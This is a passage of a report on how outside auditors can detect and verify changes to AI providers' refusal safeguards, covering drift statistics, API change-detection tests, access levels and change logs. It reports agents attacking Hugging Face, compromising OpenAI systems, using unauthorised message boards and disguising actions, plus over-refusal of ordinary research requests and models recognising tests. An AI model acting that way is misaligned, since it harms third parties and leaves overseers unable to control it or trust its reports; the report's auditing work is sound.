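The formula assumes that the auditor draws new requests each time. With a fixed set, the auditor can compare results request by request, and only requests whose results changed count as evidence. If 25 of every 1,000 requests stop being refused and 5 start being refused, the refusal rate has again fallen by two points, but about 590 requests are now enough to detect the change. This advantage is smaller if answers vary at random. If chance flips another 30 per 1,000 in each direction, the auditor needs about 1,760 requests.

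An auditor can measure this random variation by running the whole set twice on the first day. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues did something similar and found that the same version gave inconsistent results in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases. It also notes that none of the earlier drift studies it reviews states the smallest change that the study could have detected. A finding of no change has little value without that figure.

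### Why near-boundary requests react most

When a provider moves a classifier's threshold, the result changes only for requests that score between the old threshold and the new one. In the invented table of ten biology requests near the start of this report, lowering the threshold from 0.70 to 0.40 changed three results. An auditor who sent only the other seven requests would not have detected the move.

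The same holds for a model whose refusals vary at random. Under the Rasch model, a small shift in the model's willingness to answer changes the refusal rate *p* in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is one half. The table shows the effect of the same shift on three groups of requests.

| Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Requests needed per round |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 385 |
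| 10% | 6.9% | 1,260 |
| 1% | 0.67% | 11,800 |

Near-boundary requests can still miss important changes. A set about virology won't detect a new rule on chemistry, and a set written entirely in plain language may miss a fault that lets through forbidden requests in coded words. After a large shift, the system may also answer or refuse nearly everything in the set, so the auditor can't detect further movement in the same direction. The auditor then has to find new near-boundary requests and run both sets side by side for a few rounds so that the old and new results can be compared.

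### Keeping false alarms down

Even if nothing changes all year, 52 independent weekly tests at 5% significance have a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). The auditor should expect two or three.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each weekly result must be significant at about the 0.1% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in the year to 5% or less, but detecting the fall from 50% to 40% then takes about 840 requests a week instead of 385. An auditor who tracks ten subjects separately has to correct for 520 tests.

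A sequential test needs fewer requests because it adds up evidence from week to week. One of the oldest is the CUSUM chart, which E. S. Page published in 1954. Suppose an auditor sends 100 new near-boundary requests a week and knows from earlier rounds that the system refuses 50% of them. Chance moves the weekly rate by about 5 percentage points (one standard error). To watch for a fall, the auditor keeps a running total:

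new total = max(0, old total + (50 − this week's rate) − 5)

Subtracting 5 each week stops ordinary variation from building up. The auditor raises an alarm when the total passes 15.

| Week | Refusal rate | Calculation | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 0 + 3 − 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 41% | 0 + 9 − 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 39% | 4 + 11 − 5 | 10 |
| 4 | 42% | 10 + 8 − 5 | 13 |
| 5 | 38% | 13 + 12 − 5 | 20 (**alarm**) |

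No single week here would have set off an alarm under the Bonferroni correction, which requires a rate of about 33% or lower with 100 requests. If the auditor keeps a second total to watch for rises, the chance of a false alarm is roughly 5% a year. The chart would detect a lasting fall to 40% after about four weeks on average. These figures depend on an accurate starting rate. If the auditor set it 5 points too high, a false alarm would occur within about four months on average.

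### Cheaper tests for changes to the model

Sending hundreds of borderline requests a week costs money and may affect how the provider treats the account. Researchers have found much cheaper ways to detect changes to the model itself without sending any sensitive requests.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. These values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because servers process each request in a batch with other people's. The test therefore averages each token's log probability over several replies, before and after, and takes the mean absolute difference across all *n* tokens:

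*D* = (1/*n*) × Σ |average before − average after|

As in Model Equality Testing, the researchers shuffle the labels to check whether chance could explain the difference.

On 290 deliberately altered copies of five open models, this score ranked an altered copy above an unaltered one about 91.5% of the time, versus 67% for Model Equality Testing. The score could detect a single step of fine-tuning, and using it for hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146.

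The researchers then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. To limit false alarms, they flagged a change only when the difference between one 24-reply window and the next was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and exceeded a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them on open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No provider confirmed any of them. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The 37 alarms are well supported, but nobody outside the companies knows what caused them.

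Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need them. It uses "border inputs", on which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness, a model usually begins its answer to a given input with the same token every time. On a border input, tiny numerical differences on the server can make it begin with either of the two. Almost any change to the model breaks the tie, after which the model begins with the same token every time.

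If the model picks one of two tokens with probability *p* at temperature *T*, the squared signal-to-noise ratio for a small change is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*)/*T*². When the two tokens are tied, *p* is one half, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. Without a tie, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks much faster than *T*², and the ratio falls to zero. The same factor, *p*(1 − *p*), makes near-boundary requests informative about refusals.

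To find border inputs, the researchers send short random inputs three times each and keep those whose three replies are not all the same. They record 50 replies to each of five border inputs, and later check three replies to each. If every input splits evenly between two tokens, an unchanged model would give three matching replies to each of the five inputs in only about one in 1,000 checks (0.25⁵).

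With hourly checks costing $2.20 a year, the method ranked altered models above unaltered ones about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for the best black-box alternative at that price. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 endpoints, it found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected one Mistral model's name to a different Mistral model. This is better confirmation than the earlier study obtained, but the researchers checked only inexpensive endpoints, so the result is weak evidence about the most expensive models.

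Neither method would detect a new classifier threshold, and nor would identity tests on harmless prompts. A provider could also recognise such odd requests and keep answering them consistently after changing the model. An auditor can run these tests hourly and add extra refusal tests when they show a change, but still needs the weekly round.

### What refusal monitoring has found

Dai and colleagues' system, AI Watchman, is one of the few that have tracked refusals repeatedly under the same model names. It detected two changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60%, with no similar rise for GPT-5. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%.

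These jumps involve very few pages, since each topic has only about ten. The 20% for abortion was two pages, and the rise on Israel was from roughly two pages to six. With more than 400 topics on five systems, some jumps of this size would probably occur by chance. Over the whole study, GPT-4.1 switched between answering and refusing on 5.6% of all pages, more than the 3.9% it refused on average.

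The researchers checked the abortion result on GPT-4.1, which had also begun to refuse more on that subject, by sending four pages 100 times each. The model explicitly refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times, and never refused an unrelated control page, "Skilled worker". It also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had never recorded a refusal for that page, so a single run can miss a page that the model refuses most of the time. The repeats show how the model behaved in September, but nobody had sent the same pages 100 times in August, so the size of the increase is unknown. Dai and colleagues conclude only that refusals on abortion "did likely increase".

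The researchers also changed their method during the study. GPT-4.1 often declined to repeat a page because of its length, and from August 15 they shortened such pages and tried again. This would lower the measured refusal rate compared with July even if OpenAI had changed nothing.

RefusalBench compares successive versions of one company's model. In May 2026, Weidener and colleagues sent the same 141 requests about protein design to Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, five times each. The requests come in sets of three that share a task but differ in the protein involved.

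| Protein | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary human protein | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
| From a dangerous pathogen (borderline) | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Toxin or tightly controlled pathogen (dual-use) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Between Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 112 trials changed from an answer to a refusal and only one changed the other way. Repeated trials of the same request aren't independent, but when the researchers counted each request once, by its majority result, 23 changed to a refusal and none changed the other way, which would almost never happen by chance. A monitor using only pathogen questions would have shown a rise of a few points at most. Refusal rates had the most room to rise on requests that sounded harmless, so an auditor should choose near-boundary requests by their measured refusal rates, not by how sensitive the subject seems.

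Other recent results are mixed. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found lower refusal rates in newer GPT and Claude models than in their predecessors, but a slightly higher rate in a newer Qwen model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same alias. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* reports an "erosion" of refusal in GPT-5.1 Chat, from 6 of 20 runs to 3 of 20. If the true rate had not changed, a difference at least that large would occur about 45% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a change.

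### What changed, and whether it helped

Once an auditor is confident that refusals have changed, they can combine the tests to narrow down the cause. If refusals change while the log probabilities or border inputs stay the same, the provider has probably changed a classifier or the handling of flagged requests. If everything changes at once, the cause could be the model, the system prompt, or a new model and a new classifier released together. For closed models, Abraham and Bucknall say they cannot directly tell a change in the model from a change in how the provider deploys it.

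The provider may not have intended the change. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks. A fault that affects only some requests is hard to detect from outside. If it lowered refusals by 10 points on 16% of near-boundary requests, the overall refusal rate on such requests would fall by only 1.6 points, and detecting that drop would take about 15,000 requests per round.

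A change in the refusal rate also doesn't show whether the system became safer. For example, if an auditor monitors 200 harmless and 200 forbidden requests near the boundary, a fall in total refusals from 50% to 40% isn't enough to tell.

| Round | Harmless requests refused | Forbidden requests refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 50% |
| Later, if the classifier became more accurate | 20 of 200 | 140 of 200 | 40% |
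| Later, if it missed more forbidden requests | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 40% |

Weidener and colleagues distinguish these possibilities using Youden's J, the refusal rate on dual-use requests minus the rate on harmless ones. J fell from 0.67 for Opus 4.6 to 0.23 for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use request in the test, so the additional refusals by Opus 4.7 were almost all of ordinary research requests.

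Even this calculation relies on labels that can go out of date. If the provider has rewritten its rules to permit some of the 200 forbidden requests, answering them complies with the new policy. The provider might also have relaxed a filter because it had tightened account checks or its review of past conversations, and a refusal test measures neither.

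## What an auditor needs to see inside the company

Anthropic did not announce the hour in June 2026 when it switched off its invisible limit on Fable 5. An outsider can't find out the hour by sending requests now, but anyone with the deployment log could look it up. The provider already has, or should have, the answers to much of what outside tests leave open, and the dispute is over who else may see them.

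### The records that would settle open claims

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes outside checks on whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. It lists 24 kinds of evidence a reviewer could request and rates how confidential each one is. The table matches gaps in outside testing to records that would fill them, and the last column gives the paper's confidentiality rating for the most similar kind of evidence.

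| What outside testing leaves open | Record that would settle it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a shift in refusals came from new rules or a new threshold | The classifier's rules and threshold, for each version | Medium |
| When each safeguard changed, and on which platform | Version history with times | High |
| Whether a retrained classifier misses more forbidden requests | The company's labelled test set, scored by both versions | High |
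| What share of real sessions falls back | A random sample of production records | High |
| Which accounts get looser or stricter treatment | Lists of overrides and exemptions, with approvals | Medium |
| Whether a safeguard failed, and how long staff took to notice | Incident reports | Low |
| How staff apply the rules in practice | Interviews | Medium |

Some of these ratings look too low for safeguards. An attacker who had a classifier's rules and threshold would have a much better idea of which disguises to try, and an incident report isn't harmless until the company has fixed the fault.

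With a sample of production traffic, an auditor can measure how often a safeguard fires in ordinary use, which outsiders can't do. Suppose an auditor draws 2,000 sessions at random from a month of production records and finds a fallback in 70 of them. The rate is 3.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2.8% to 4.4%, which supports a claim that fallbacks occur in fewer than 5% of sessions. The auditor needs only a session number, a date and a marker for the fallback, so nobody has to read a user's conversation.

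Finding harmful requests that the system missed requires reading conversations, and a simple random sample would contain almost none because they are rare. The auditor can instead sample requests that the classifier scored just under the threshold. Suppose the system let through a million requests last month, and 2,000 of them scored in that band. If the auditor reads 200 of the 2,000 and finds ten within the forbidden scope, the system probably missed about 100 in the band. This estimate leaves out requests disguised well enough to score near zero, so the auditor should also read a sample of conversations that the company's later review flagged.

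An auditor with a labelled test set and both versions of Fable 5's biology classifier could calculate how the August update affected missed requests, a figure that Anthropic did not publish. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, calls this replication testing and notes that assessors usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a decision threshold. It warns that exact replication may be impossible where a method depends on trade secrets or on infrastructure that the company can't safely share. Rerunning the company's test repeats any labelling mistakes in it, so the auditor should relabel a random sample of the set without seeing the original labels.

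An outsider can't tell how many accounts are exempt from a provider's usual restrictions or who approved the exemptions. With a full list of exempt accounts, an auditor can pick some at random and ask for the approval behind each exemption. The auditor should also check whether their own account is on the list.

Interviews reveal unwritten practices, such as whether an engineer can switch off a filter during an outage without asking anyone. But staff may hold back. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* attributes this to fear of retaliation, pay that depends on the company's success, and worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. The paper also warns that staff who know reviewers will read their messages may move sensitive discussions elsewhere. Its remedies include private interviews, anonymous surveys and whistleblower protection. An auditor can also interview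 people outside the company, such as the experts who Anthropic says commented on its new biology rules.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and accepts fewer claims without checking them. The levels describe audits of whole companies, so the third column here applies them to a refusal policy.

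| Level | Time and access | What it could establish about a refusal policy | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions, with classifiers on or off | What each layer refuses in the version supplied | A different set-up in production; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews, freedom to remove any safeguard | Whether staff followed the release procedure, and whether internal test results hold up | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment |
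| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to models and safety-related messages, with continuous monitoring | When each safeguard changed, and whether the published description kept up | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Whether a hidden version runs without the safeguards | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

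Even AAL-1 would settle some claims that outsiders can't test. For example, an auditor who could switch off GPT-6 Astra's classifiers could measure the same layer that OpenAI's 91.5% figure covers. The auditor would still rely on the company's word that customers get the version it supplied for the audit.

To check whether the deployed model is the one they audited, auditors at AAL-2 build a statistical signature of the audited model and compare the deployed model against it. This comparison can miss a changed classifier, so auditors also need production records that show the classifier version and threshold in use.

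An audit can mislead if the company later relaxes a filter, replaces a classifier or changes the routing for some users, because the audit describes only the earlier configuration. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". They want a certificate to name the conditions it depends on and to lapse or drop a level when those conditions change. Under that rule, a July finding about Fable 5's biology filter would have needed review on August 6, when Anthropic replaced the classifier.

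"Frontier AI Auditing", a January 2026 paper, recommends AI Assurance Level 1 (AAL-1) as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. An AAL-2 audit can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but it assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. The paper describes AAL-1 as already achievable, projects that AAL-2 will be achievable by mid-2026, and says AAL-3 and AAL-4 might be ready in 2027 if companies and funders invest heavily. Its cost estimates, which it calls very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4.

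### Checking a company against its own policy

A compliance review is narrower and covers only whether a company does what its safety framework promises. In one version of the proposal, the company turns each promise into an objective and then into controls, which are specific procedures or technical measures. The reviewer then tests a random sample of the controls. For a refusal policy, an objective might be to keep the help page accurate after every classifier update. One control could require a named employee to compare the new rules with the page before release. The reviewer would pick several past updates and ask for the record of each comparison.

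The least demanding version of the review relies on organisation charts, board minutes, public statements and similar high-level sources. The company announces that a review took place but doesn't commit to delaying any release because of the findings. Such a review could establish who is responsible for a refusal policy, but not whether a filter ran. The most demanding version adds process records, staff interviews, system logs and live tests. It takes place every 12 months, and the company delays certain releases until it complies in key areas.

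Even the demanding version could miss a false description of a safeguard, because safety frameworks usually omit the exact filters on any one model. A company could keep every promise in its framework while misdescribing its biology classifier on a help page. A review meant to verify published safeguards would therefore have to treat statements in help pages and system cards as promises too. Vague wording can also prevent a reviewer from determining compliance. The proposal allows reviewers to report this and suggests that they list the commitments that need sharper definitions.

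### An experiment on access, data and compute

Companies and auditors mostly argue about access to the model. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what that access is worth compared with sending more queries or using more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that takes in whatever the auditor can see and gives a verdict. Then they trained probes under every combination of three resources:

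- **Access** began with the model's output alone. The next level added the raw score or word probabilities behind the output, and later levels added the model's hidden layers, one at a time, from the output back towards the input.
- **Data** was the number of queries to the model, or of transcripts from it.
- **Compute** was the number of adjustable parameters in the probe.

Researchers ran each combination of resources 64 times with different random starting conditions. If two combinations gave equally good audits, one resource could substitute for the other.

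The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data, deliberately giving them gaps of different sizes. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from between 4 and 100 queries and their answers.

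In the second task, a dishonest developer answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 more classifiers and built one honest and one manipulated response for every query. They took the manipulated response from the most similar input that the model put in the opposite class with about the same confidence, so that the false answer looked plausible.

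The third task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The system prompt told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answered correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the system prompt.

For the second and third tasks, the score is the AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen dishonest response above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.50, and a perfect probe gives 1.

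| Task | Effect of more access | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (average error) | Falls by 0.01–0.03 | Falls by 0.04–0.10, for all but small probes | Falls by 0.02–0.10 |
| Manipulated responses (AUROC) | Rises by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
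| Lies (AUROC) | Rises by 0.13 with the last hidden layer, then by 0.01 or less per layer | Rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | Rises by 0.035 at most, with 3,000 transcripts |

Access mattered most for detecting manipulated responses. A probe given only the final prediction scored about 0.50 regardless of the number of queries, because the model could plausibly have given the false answers. For the fairness gap, the outputs contained the information needed, so more queries and a larger probe helped more than greater access.

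Lie detection was in between. With 3,000 transcripts but no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 they reached with only 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, they reached 0.98. The gain from full access also varied by model. It was 0.21 on Mistral, where the reply text alone gave 0.78, but only 0.08 on Gemma, where the text gave 0.91.

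The probes did much worse on kinds of lies absent from their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure changed its usual answer, Llama and Mistral probes did no better than guessing. More data often made this worse, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the lies they were trained on.

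### What the experiment implies for deployed safeguards

None of the three tasks involved refusals, so any conclusion about safeguards is by analogy. Like the fairness gap, a refusal rate is an average over outputs, so an auditor comparing refusals on two types of account would probably learn more from extra queries than from access to the model's internals. Checking whether a provider is supplying special answers is closer to the second task, where extra queries alone did not help.

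The second task used classifiers with five input features and three hidden layers of at most 32 units. Anthropic's safety classifiers are fine-tuned language models, which are much larger. The probe also learned from about 1,050 other classifiers with examples already marked honest or manipulated, and no auditor has a collection like that for a commercial safeguard. Even in this favourable setting, the gains in the table add up to an average score of only about 0.69. The simulated developer did not try to forge the hidden layers, though a determined one might.

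The lie-detection results come from models of a realistic size, but the probes did poorly on new kinds of lies. A probe that works well on an open model might fail on a provider's own model or on a form of deception missing from the probe's training data. The published maps also show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, so an auditor who trained a single probe should expect somewhat worse results.

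Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over the three resources, with a company offering more queries if it withholds its model's internals. That could be a fair trade for measuring refusal rates. But the experiment did not vary access to logs or internal documents, which the researchers name as a possible extension, so its results can't show how many extra queries would make up for a missing version history. Without that history, an auditor couldn't determine the hour at which Anthropic's hidden limit stopped, however many extra queries the company allowed.

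### When the provider recognises the auditor

A provider can often identify an auditor from the account name, the payment details or hundreds of similar requests. It could apply a stricter threshold to that account or send the auditor's requests to a version with better safeguards. The auditor's results would then be accurate only for that account.

Providers can already change safeguards for a single user, sometimes for good reasons. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the attack. The model's cybersecurity classifiers interfered with this work, so OpenAI gave them access without the classifiers. OpenAI told them about this change, but an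 auditor would have no easy way to notice a change made secretly.

Unannounced accounts are the simplest defence against a company treating its auditor differently from other users. The auditor compares the account in its own name with ordinary accounts that other people opened, matched for age and subscription type. If the auditor's account gets stricter refusals than all of its matches, the auditor has grounds to ask for that account's settings.

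The auditor can then use these accounts to test the company's records. Suppose the auditor sends 60 unannounced requests over a month and later asks for the production log. All 60 should be there, with the outcomes the auditor saw. If the company had removed 5% of its records at random, the chance that all 60 would still be there is about 4.6% (0.95⁶⁰). A mismatch in the outcomes would be evidence that the log doesn't record what users received. The check works only if the company can't pick out the auditor's requests and preserve them.

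The auditor, not the company, should draw any sample of logs. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 agent transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later supplied 1,196 from a broader search, including some from the first set. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the agents' message board and looked for each one's transcript. They concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. A safeguard auditor could run a similar check by picking blocked requests at random from billing records and tracing each to a classifier's log.

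Unannounced accounts don't help when the model recognises a test, and Goyal and colleagues cite research finding that language models often do. An auditor with access to real traffic could replay a sample of genuine requests, which contain fewer signs of a test. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* warns that employees may also change their practices around an expected review, which it calls "review-time behavior". It suggests timing some reviews to coincide with a release, when extra care does the most good. Brundage and colleagues include regular unannounced inspections only at AAL-4.

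### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows what access one company granted after a serious incident. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. It then invited in two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

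The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, because OpenAI asked them back twice after they wrote in draft reports that the data had gaps. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI added, about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, how they reasoned and collaborated, and whether they hid their actions. The agreement excluded all other questions, including how well the safeguards worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13, although agents had used unauthorised message boards since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13.

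The investigators could not send requests to the main model involved, an internal research prototype. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone outside from testing whether the model would behave the same way again. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's data systems and had to ask for each dataset. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning, and they spoke in depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

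OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the published report except the broad scope and terms of the work. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. Because of these restrictions, they stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the report notes it. Readers can't check that statement, but it would have been hard for the investigators to make if OpenAI had cut a major finding.

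OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Goyal and colleagues had not seen that account, and confirming it was outside their remit. They call theirs the only external investigation, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also credits outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, with validating key findings.

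The investigators were given such long transcripts that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That is within Brundage and colleagues' estimated cost range for an entire AAL-1 audit. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. They also estimate that the agents disguised some of their actions in more than 7% of the transcripts, though every case they found was small. An auditor who relies on logs to check safeguards should therefore find out whether the AI system could write to those logs.

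In a discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. For verifying safeguards, the narrow scope was a greater limitation than the redactions. The cybersecurity classifiers were deliberately off during the test. The investigators thought these classifiers would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but the agreement didn't let them assess this.

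### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have good reasons to limit what auditors see. A leaked set of classifier rules would help competitors and attackers, and traffic samples contain private conversations. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may bar foreign nationals from seeing some technical material, and that an auditor with several AI clients could carry information between them. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* cites an Amazon Web Services insider who found a weakness during a security review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data.

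According to the same proposal, banks and cloud companies routinely let private firms review their security, and Anthropic already holds an outside security certification. Many of the proposed protections come from such industries. The auditor works in the company's offices or on a monitored laptop, and the company keeps a record of every file opened. Different people can examine different parts of the system so nobody sees all of it. Contracts make auditors liable for leaks.

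These protections also let the company watch the audit. A record of opened files shows which exemptions the auditor is looking into, and a monitored laptop reveals the test requests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company can't observe, and a commitment not to view, keep or train on the auditor's material without consent. Anthropic's rule that prompts to Fable 5 be kept for 30 days conflicts with that commitment. Secure hardware that hides each side's material from the other might resolve the conflict. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but as of January 2026 only on small systems outside production.

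Giving auditors only the data they need to check each claim protects users best. Auditors can check a claimed fallback rate from counts alone. To check for wrongly blocked requests, they need the text, but the company can first remove names and contact details. It must not remove too much, because a laboratory's name or a user's stated job may have made a request look dangerous. For those cases, one or two auditors could read the full conversation on site.

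If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count the refusal against it, as they say financial auditors do. They also want arbitration for disputes. For example, if a provider claimed that fewer than 5% of sessions fall back but wouldn't release even the counts, privacy would be a weak excuse, since the counts identify nobody. Refusing to hand over the classifier's exact threshold would be easier to defend, provided the auditor could read it on site.

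## Change logs and technical proofs of what is running

A provider can replace a classifier the day after an audit ends, even if the auditor had full access. Until the next audit, outsiders depend on the provider to report the change or on technical evidence of which software is running. Reporting takes far fewer resources, so most proposals begin with it.

### Which changes a provider should report

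Abraham and Bucknall point out that current disclosure rules use phrases such as "material change" without defining how much a system's behaviour has to change to qualify. They propose three triggers instead, each with its own duty.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on fixed safety tests, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
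| Drift | Answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a calibrated threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | An edit to a system prompt, classifier, search component, routing rule, tool access, computing budget or tokenizer | Log the change within a fixed period |

Retraining a classifier would always set off the component trigger. It would also set off the capability trigger if refusals moved far enough.

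Abraham and Bucknall call the thresholds illustrative and don't put figures on them, but the figures determine which changes are caught. In the protein-design tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of requests about ordinary human proteins, up from 33.3% for the previous version. If such requests made up 1% of a general safety test, that jump would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.43 percentage points, which is too little to cross a one-point threshold.

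A provider could also tune its system to the reference tests and let it drift everywhere else. Private and rotating tests reduce this risk, as they do for outside monitoring. The component trigger avoids it, because every edit requires a log entry, whatever its effect on the tests. But outsiders can't see edits, so this trigger depends on honest reporting. It would also cover trivial edits, such as a corrected typo in a system prompt. The extra entries are probably worth having, because otherwise the provider would decide which edits were trivial.

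Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to resist fixed thresholds because they raise providers' costs and expose them to more auditing, but argue that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already work under formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes.

### What a log entry would contain

The entry below is invented. It records a change to a biology classifier, with enough detail for an auditor to test it.

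| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | Live on the company's own app and API from 14:00 UTC on 3 March, and on two cloud platforms from 10 March |
| Component | Biology input classifier, version 7 (replaces version 6) |
| Reason | Users reported blocks on questions about blood tests |
| Scope | All ordinary accounts; no change for approved researchers |
| Harmless requests stopped | 46 of 1,000 before, 12 of 1,000 after |
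| Forbidden requests missed | 6 of 1,000 before, 9 of 1,000 after |
| Evidence held back | Rules, threshold and test requests; the outside auditor received them on 5 March |

The entry gives both kinds of error, measured on the same requests before and after the change. It also gives counts, which show that three extra misses in 1,000 could easily be chance. The provider would need a larger test to show that the new classifier catches forbidden requests as well as the old one did.

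The exact time lets users work out which safeguard applied to a past answer, which they couldn't do when Anthropic withdrew its invisible limit on Fable 5. Customers on the cloud platforms can see from the separate dates that they still have the old filter.

An auditor who runs weekly refusal tests can compare the results with the log. A fall in refusals after 3 March would match this entry, while a shift with no entry would suggest an unreported change or a fault the provider hadn't noticed. Abraham and Bucknall propose tracking such omissions over time, for example by measuring the share of deployed versions with no changelog entry. An outsider can calculate this only for the versions they detect, so the true share could be higher.

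### Europe's log of moderation decisions

The European Union already runs a public log of decisions by private companies. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to submit each content moderation decision, with a statement of reasons, to a European Commission database "without undue delay". *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) reports that the database opened in September 2023 and describes it as the first resource that lets outsiders track and compare real moderation actions across platforms. *Automated Transparency* (2024), a legal and empirical study, contrasts the database, whose raw records researchers can analyse for themselves, with the transparency reports that companies also publish.

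The usefulness of the records depends on what the platforms enter. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) compared the format with ten questions that a record of a disputed decision should answer, and found that each of the 35 fields bears on at least one of them. Every published record includes the platform's name and whether the decision was automated. But in the study's worked example, the only information about the limits of the decision came from a field indicating that the content was not illegal, and 20 of 25 real statements did not give that answer. A form can therefore have fields for the right information without collecting it. The sample had one statement per platform, which is too few to rank them, and a language model did the coding, which the author checked. The study doesn't fault the database, which has to work at scale and leave out personal data.

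Platforms also report on themselves, so the database is missing any decision a platform didn't submit. An analyst could compare a platform's totals in the database with those in its transparency report, although the platform supplies both.

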